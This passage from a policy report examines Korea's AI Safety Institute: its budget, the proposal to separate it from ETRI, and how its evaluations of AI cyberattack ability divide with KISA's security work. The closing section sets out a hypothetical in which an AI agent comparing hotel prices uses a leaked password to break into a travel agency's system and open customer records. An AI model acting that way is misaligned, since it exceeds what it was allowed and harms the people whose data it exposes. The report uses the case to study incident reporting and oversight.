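| Britain | about 200, more than 100 of them technical | – | about 121.6 |

The staffing gap is somewhat smaller than it looks, because the Korean figure leaves out the institute's policy and research staff, while the British total covers the whole organisation. Lee compared six with 200 again at the October audit, but six with "more than 100" would be a closer comparison. The gap is still large, and the British institute's budget is nearly 14 times the Korean institute's. The British institute also has priority access to £1.5 billion worth of national computing resources, so it has more resources than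 its own budget shows.

Kim Myung-joo told ZDNet Korea that Britain had the best evaluation technology and that the institute was working to catch up.

### The ministry's spending on AI safety

A week later, Lee Ju-hui, another Democratic Party lawmaker, criticised the ministry's draft budget for 2027. It contained 27.4 billion won for AI safety and trust and 6.149 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure, a ratio of 1 to 224. Lee counted safety testing, red teaming, measures against deepfakes, and work on ethics and impact assessment as safety and trust, and model development, computing and data as performance and infrastructure (박, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*).

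The 27.4 billion won is for all of the ministry's safety work, not just the institute. The same headings could include projects at TTA, NIA or universities, and Lee's figures do not divide the money between agencies. Safety spending would rise by 36% from 2026, which implies about 20 billion won that year. The institute's 8.9 billion won would be a little under half of the 2026 total if all of it counts as safety and trust.

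The larger sum in the 1 to 224 ratio includes 3.85 trillion won for a single project to buy GPU servers. Without that project, the ratio would be about 1 to 84. Safety research can also use computing, and if the ministry reserved even a small part of the new servers for the institute, it could ease the shortage that Lee Jeong-heon described. But the trend supports Lee Ju-hui's complaint. The ratio was only 1 to 36 in 2024, and spending on performance and infrastructure would grow by 116% in 2027, more than three times as fast as spending on safety.

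In September, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote that Korea could not risk slowing down and should press the accelerator on research and industry but have brakes that work, according to inews24's *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'"* (2026). At the audit on 6 October, Lee Ju-hui asked whether the government was pressing only the accelerator. The ministry said it would announce safety measures in December, according to 이데일리's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). These are probably the measures in the master plan.

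### Should the institute be independent?

Lee Jeong-heon wants the National Assembly to amend the AI Basic Act to give the institute legal independence, its own budget and the power to manage its own staff. Lee argues that being part of ETRI makes it harder for the institute to recruit experts and evaluate AI independently.

The recruitment argument is the more convincing of the two. People who can test advanced models can also work for AI companies, and an institute that controlled its own hiring could compete for them more easily. But new powers would not help much without more money, and there may also be too few specialists to hire. Park Ji-hwan, who runs the Korean company Think for BL, told ZDNet Korea that the country has no full public programme for training experts in AI trustworthiness. His company sells such training and would benefit from such a programme, but his point is still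 relevant to Lee's plan.

Separating the institute from ETRI would only partly protect its findings. ETRI develops AI technology itself, so the institute runs some risk of a conflict of interest when it evaluates its host's work. The larger conflict comes from the ministry, which funds some of the models the institute tests. An institute outside ETRI would still face this problem if the ministry decided its budget and appointed its director. An amendment to address this would need to protect the director from dismissal over unwelcome results and give the institute the right to publish them.

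Staying at ETRI would let the small institute share ETRI's researchers, laboratories and administration, which it would otherwise have to spend part of its budget replacing. Moving could also interrupt its work just as the government wants it to test more powerful models.

The press reports on Lee's proposal and the October audit include no response from the ministry or ETRI to the case for independence. The ministry's general position is that Korea needs to be better at handling advanced AI, as Lee Jin-su, the official in charge of AI policy planning, said when announcing the master plan's working group two days after Lee Jeong-heon's figures came out. That position supports giving the institute more resources, but it does not commit the ministry to moving it out of ETRI.

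In September, Lee Jeong-heon called for an amendment but did not name a bill. None of the bills that 안 described in August would make the institute independent. A proposal to amend the AI Basic Act would at least fit the government's approach to new legislation. On 6 November the presidential council decided to amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026).

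Independence from ETRI would probably simplify the institute's dealings with IITP, because the institute could apply for grants, sign agreements and hire project researchers in its own name. The ministry and IITP would still choose the topics, and the institute would still have to compete with universities and companies. A larger core budget would help it more, because it could then pay for routine evaluations without relying on grants.

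Independence would change the institute's relationship with NIA less. The institute could make agreements with NIA directly and decide how many people to put on policy work. But NIA would remain the AI Policy Center, and both could go on studying AI's effects on society. If lawmakers reopen Article 12 to make the institute independent, they could also specify in that amendment which of these studies belong to NIA. The ministry could settle this sooner by agreement.

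## Where does the institute's work end and KISA's begin?

KISA helps companies protect their computer systems, including AI systems, and it increasingly uses AI to do so. The institute tests whether an AI model could carry out a cyberattack or help someone with one. Their work overlaps most when both study the same advanced model, because a model that is good at finding security flaws is useful to both defenders and attackers.

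### Protecting AI, using AI and testing AI

"AI security" can mean three different jobs. The first is protecting AI systems from attack, such as stopping outsiders from tricking a bank's chatbot into revealing account details. The second is using AI for defence, such as when the bank uses a model to search its own software for flaws. The third is testing a model's ability to attack, such as finding out whether it could break into a bank's network.

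| Job | KISA | The institute |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting AI systems from attack | Main role: writes security guidance for AI agents and for AI in machines | Smaller role: tests whether people can get around a model's safeguards |
| Using AI for defence | Main role: tries out models that find flaws and helps small firms use AI-based security services | Not one of its listed policy tasks |
| Testing whether AI could attack | Smaller role: learns about attack abilities when it tries out models for defence | Main role: tests how far a model could get in an attack |

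KISA's role in defence comes partly from the ministry, which gave it new work in a plan of 29 May 2026. Lee's *Government launches public private response system for hacker grade AI cyber threats* describes the plan in detail. The main evidence for the institute's role is its own website, which lists national security among its tasks. KISA's part in testing attack abilities is an inference from its trials of American models.

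### KISA's AI work

KISA counted 2,383 cyber incidents in 2025, up 26% from 1,887 the year before. These figures appear in the presidential council's *보안 취약점 신고·조치·공개 제도(CVD/VDP) 도입 로드맵* (2026), a roadmap for working with ethical hackers to find and fix flaws. The council argued that Korea relied too much on one-off security checks.

Advanced AI made the problem more urgent. In spring 2026, through Project Glasswing, the American company Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, a model that can find software flaws about as well as human experts, so they could fix the flaws before attackers used them. The project's first report counted more than 16,000 flaws. The Korean government analysed 88 that were already public, found two that affected Korea and asked the security chiefs of 28,000 companies to prepare.

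The ministry's May plan sets up a vulnerability management centre at KISA, which collects reports of flaws and their patches and sends the information to companies and ministries. The National Security Office, in the president's office, coordinates the wider response. KISA is also a natural candidate for the flaw-reporting agency in the national action plan, though the May plan, as Lee describes it, does not give it that title.

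KISA gained access to two of the models that had prompted the plan. On 3 June the ministry announced that KISA had joined Project Glasswing and could use Mythos, Reuters reported. By 12 June KISA was also running practical tests of an OpenAI cybersecurity model, according to 이데일리's *KISA, GPT-5.5 사이버 테스트…AI 보안 대응 산업화 시동* (2026). It had access through OpenAI's programme for governments, which the ministry had joined about two weeks earlier.

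American export controls cut Korean users off from Mythos later in June, as SBS Star's *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls* reported. The United States had lifted the controls by 1 July, but the Korean government and companies still could not say when their work would restart, according to inews24. On 9 September, OpenAI announced that it would extend access to its cybersecurity models to five Korean companies. Until then, the models had gone mainly to the government and public bodies such as KISA (박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 사이버 보안 접근권 '데이브레이크' 韓 기업 5개사 확대*).

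KISA also advises companies on protecting their own AI. On 15 September it announced it had started work on version 2.0 of its AI security guide, which will cover autonomous agents (김, in *KISA, 자율 AI 에이전트 대상 보안 가이드 2.0 개발*). The institute already tests agents, and TTA, which has its own section for preventing hacking, plans to certify them. A developer could soon get advice about the same product from all three.

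KISA publishes "security models" for particular industries, which are guidance on threats and defences, not AI models. It had finished eight by the end of 2025, including ones for self-driving cars, smart factories and robots. The next is due at the end of December 2026 and covers "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. KISA also plans penetration tests for the robot industry in 2027, with security specialists trying to break into products or systems to find their weaknesses. *KISA "피지컬AI 보안모델 곧 선봬...AI기반 SECaaS 내년 시행* (방, 2026) reports these plans.

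In 2027, small firms will get help using AI-based security services that an outside provider runs over the internet, instead of buying and operating their own. KISA plans to invite applications in February. The programme extends KISA's existing work, which supported 394 firms with online security services in 2026.

Many small firms need help with security. 방 reports that only 28.8% of companies with 10 to 49 employees have an information-security organisation, and that 70.4% of firms spend less than 5 million won on security. But public support for regional small firms has fallen from 155.5 billion won in 2023 to 58 billion in 2026. Better tools may not make up for that cut, since a firm still needs someone to act on the warnings.

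Under the May plan, the government will also offer small firms a web tool for checking their own security, and will use advanced AI models to look for flaws in their products. These are uses of AI for defence, even when the product is itself an AI system.

### The institute's cyber-risk testing

The institute wants to know what a model would allow an attacker to do. Evaluators can test this by giving the model separate security problems and counting how many it solves. Kim Myung-joo told ZDNet Korea that evaluators also need to see whether an agent can find a weakness, get into a system and reach a goal.

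A model that does well on separate problems might still fail to combine its skills in a real attack. But an agent that can try again after each failure may get further than its score on single problems suggests. The longer tests need more computing power, which the institute is short of.

In its national-security work, the Korea AI Safety Institute tests models. It says it also collects information on AI risks from Korea and abroad, assesses weaknesses that AI creates in national infrastructure and develops countermeasures. This work is close to KISA's. The May plan also covers infrastructure, as part of the security checks that the relevant ministries are to make on about 1,200 major companies.

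It would make sense for the institute to study whether new models make power networks easier to attack, and for KISA to help an electricity company find and fix its security flaws. But the institute's description does not specify this division, and "countermeasures" could include practical security advice.

### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

In June 2026 Korea signed agreements with both companies on consecutive days. Neither gives the institute a general right to test models before release.

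The institute itself signed the agreement with OpenAI on 17 June. They will share methods and benchmarks for testing AI in high-risk fields, and technical information for tests that reflect Korean language and society. The agreement extends an October 2025 agreement between the ministry and OpenAI. *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU* (박, 2026) suggests that it could also help the government check whether a model has reached the AI Basic Act's computing threshold, since officials need the developer's cooperation to do so. ZDNet Korea reported that the institute and OpenAI left the specific projects and timetable to later talks.

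The 17 June agreement covers safety only. Cooperation with OpenAI on security runs separately through the government access programme, where KISA tests the models.

The agreement the ministry signed with Anthropic on 18 June covers both safety and security. The institute is responsible for the safety part, which includes evaluating models and agents. The security part covers finding flaws, including in the financial sector, and sharing information about threats. Reports by ZDNet Korea and Digital Today, in *Science ministry Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security*, name no Korean body for this part. KISA is the likely choice because it joined Project Glasswing two weeks before the signing, but financial regulators would probably take part in work on banks.

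| Agreement | Safety part | Security part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 17 June 2026 | The institute | Not covered; KISA tests models under a separate programme |
| Anthropic, 18 June 2026 | The institute | No body named; probably KISA |

The government had considered giving the institute a larger role in security. On 11 May the ministry met Anthropic to discuss Mythos, and Kim and a KISA director, Oh Jin-young, attended. The Asia Business Daily's *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues* reported that the ministry was then considering joining Project Glasswing with the institute at the centre. Three weeks later the ministry named KISA as the participant. The change makes sense because the project is about finding and fixing flaws, but it also shows that the ministry had not settled the division of work before the opportunity arose.

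The closest thing to joint work between the institute and KISA that a news search found was a meeting both attended, reported in Digital Today's *Govt asks Anthropic to share info ahead of vulnerability disclosure*. The intelligence service, the foreign ministry and two financial bodies were also there. The search found no formal agreement, joint guide or joint exercise between the institute and KISA, though they may have arrangements they have not publicised. KISA was not on the AI Safety Consortium's 2024 membership list.

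### An example: an AI agent breaks in by mistake

Suppose a foreign company uses an AI agent to compare hotel prices. The agent finds a password that someone left in a public file and, without being told to break in, uses it to log in to a Korean travel agency's booking system and open customer records.

Article 48-3 of the Network Act, the law that governs KISA's work, requires online service providers such as the travel agency to report an incident at once to the science minister or KISA, as Shin & Kim explain. Because the agent opened customer records, the travel agency must also report a data breach to the Personal Information Protection Commission or KISA within 72 hours, according to Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*. KISA can therefore receive both reports, but the two duties are separate.

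It is less clear whether the foreign company must tell anyone in Korea. If Article 32 of the AI Basic Act applied, the model's developer would have to report the accident to the science minister, but the article doesn't cover most systems.

**Investigating the intrusion.** Under the old rules, an official investigation began only after the affected company reported an incident, and critics said this delayed the response (BKL's *Amendment to the IT Network Act* (2026)). An amendment in force since 1 October 2026 created a review committee at the ministry to consider whether a suspected incident needs investigating. The committee had started work in May as an advisory body, according to Shin & Kim. In its May plan, the ministry promised to activate the committee immediately if there are signs of an incident involving an AI service. An investigation could therefore begin even if the travel agency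 had not noticed the agent or had chosen not to report it.

KISA would probably do the technical work, since it normally responds to attacks on private companies. It could use the travel agency's records to find out when the agent logged in and what it opened. If the agent had entered a government network instead, the National Intelligence Service would lead.

The travel agency's records would not show why the agent used the password. The user's instructions might have been too broad, or the model might have wrongly concluded that it had permission. The institute is the Korean body best placed to find out, because it could recreate the situation in a virtual environment and see whether the agent uses the password again. But it would need access to the same model, and its general work on AI incidents does not show that it is officially responsible for a case like this.

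The best evidence would be the agent's logs, which record its instructions and actions. The foreign company or its AI supplier would hold them. The Network Act has an article on acts done overseas, listed in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English text, so the Act may still apply to a company abroad. That does not settle whether Korean investigators could obtain the logs in practice, or whether the institute could see them.

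Kim has proposed a reporting and cooperation procedure that would let Korean authorities receive the relevant information and investigate when an AI incident abroad harms people in Korea. Kim also told ZDNet Korea that investigators need the logs to distinguish a bad instruction from a bad decision by the AI.

| Step | Responsible body | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Report the intrusion | The travel agency, to the ministry or KISA | Settled in law |
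| Report the data breach | The travel agency, to the privacy regulator or KISA | Settled in law |
| Tell Korean authorities about the agent's mistake | The foreign company | Open for most AI systems |
| Review whether to investigate | The ministry's committee | Settled in law |
| Investigate the intrusion | KISA, for a private company | Customary |
| Study the model's behaviour | Probably the institute | Open |
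| Demand the agent's logs | No clearly responsible body | Open |

A customer who saw a strange booking could report it through the institute's planned AI safety portal, which would pass the report to the responsible agency. Until the portal opens, one of the institute's 80 volunteer reporters could report it. The travel agency would still have a legal duty to report in either case.

The portal's staff will need clear rules for where to send each report. A break-in should go to KISA and a chatbot's dangerous advice to the institute, but the hotel agent's mistake is both a break-in and a sign of unsafe behaviour. If the staff sent the report only to KISA, the travel agency might fix the flaw in its system while the same agent kept using other people's passwords elsewhere.
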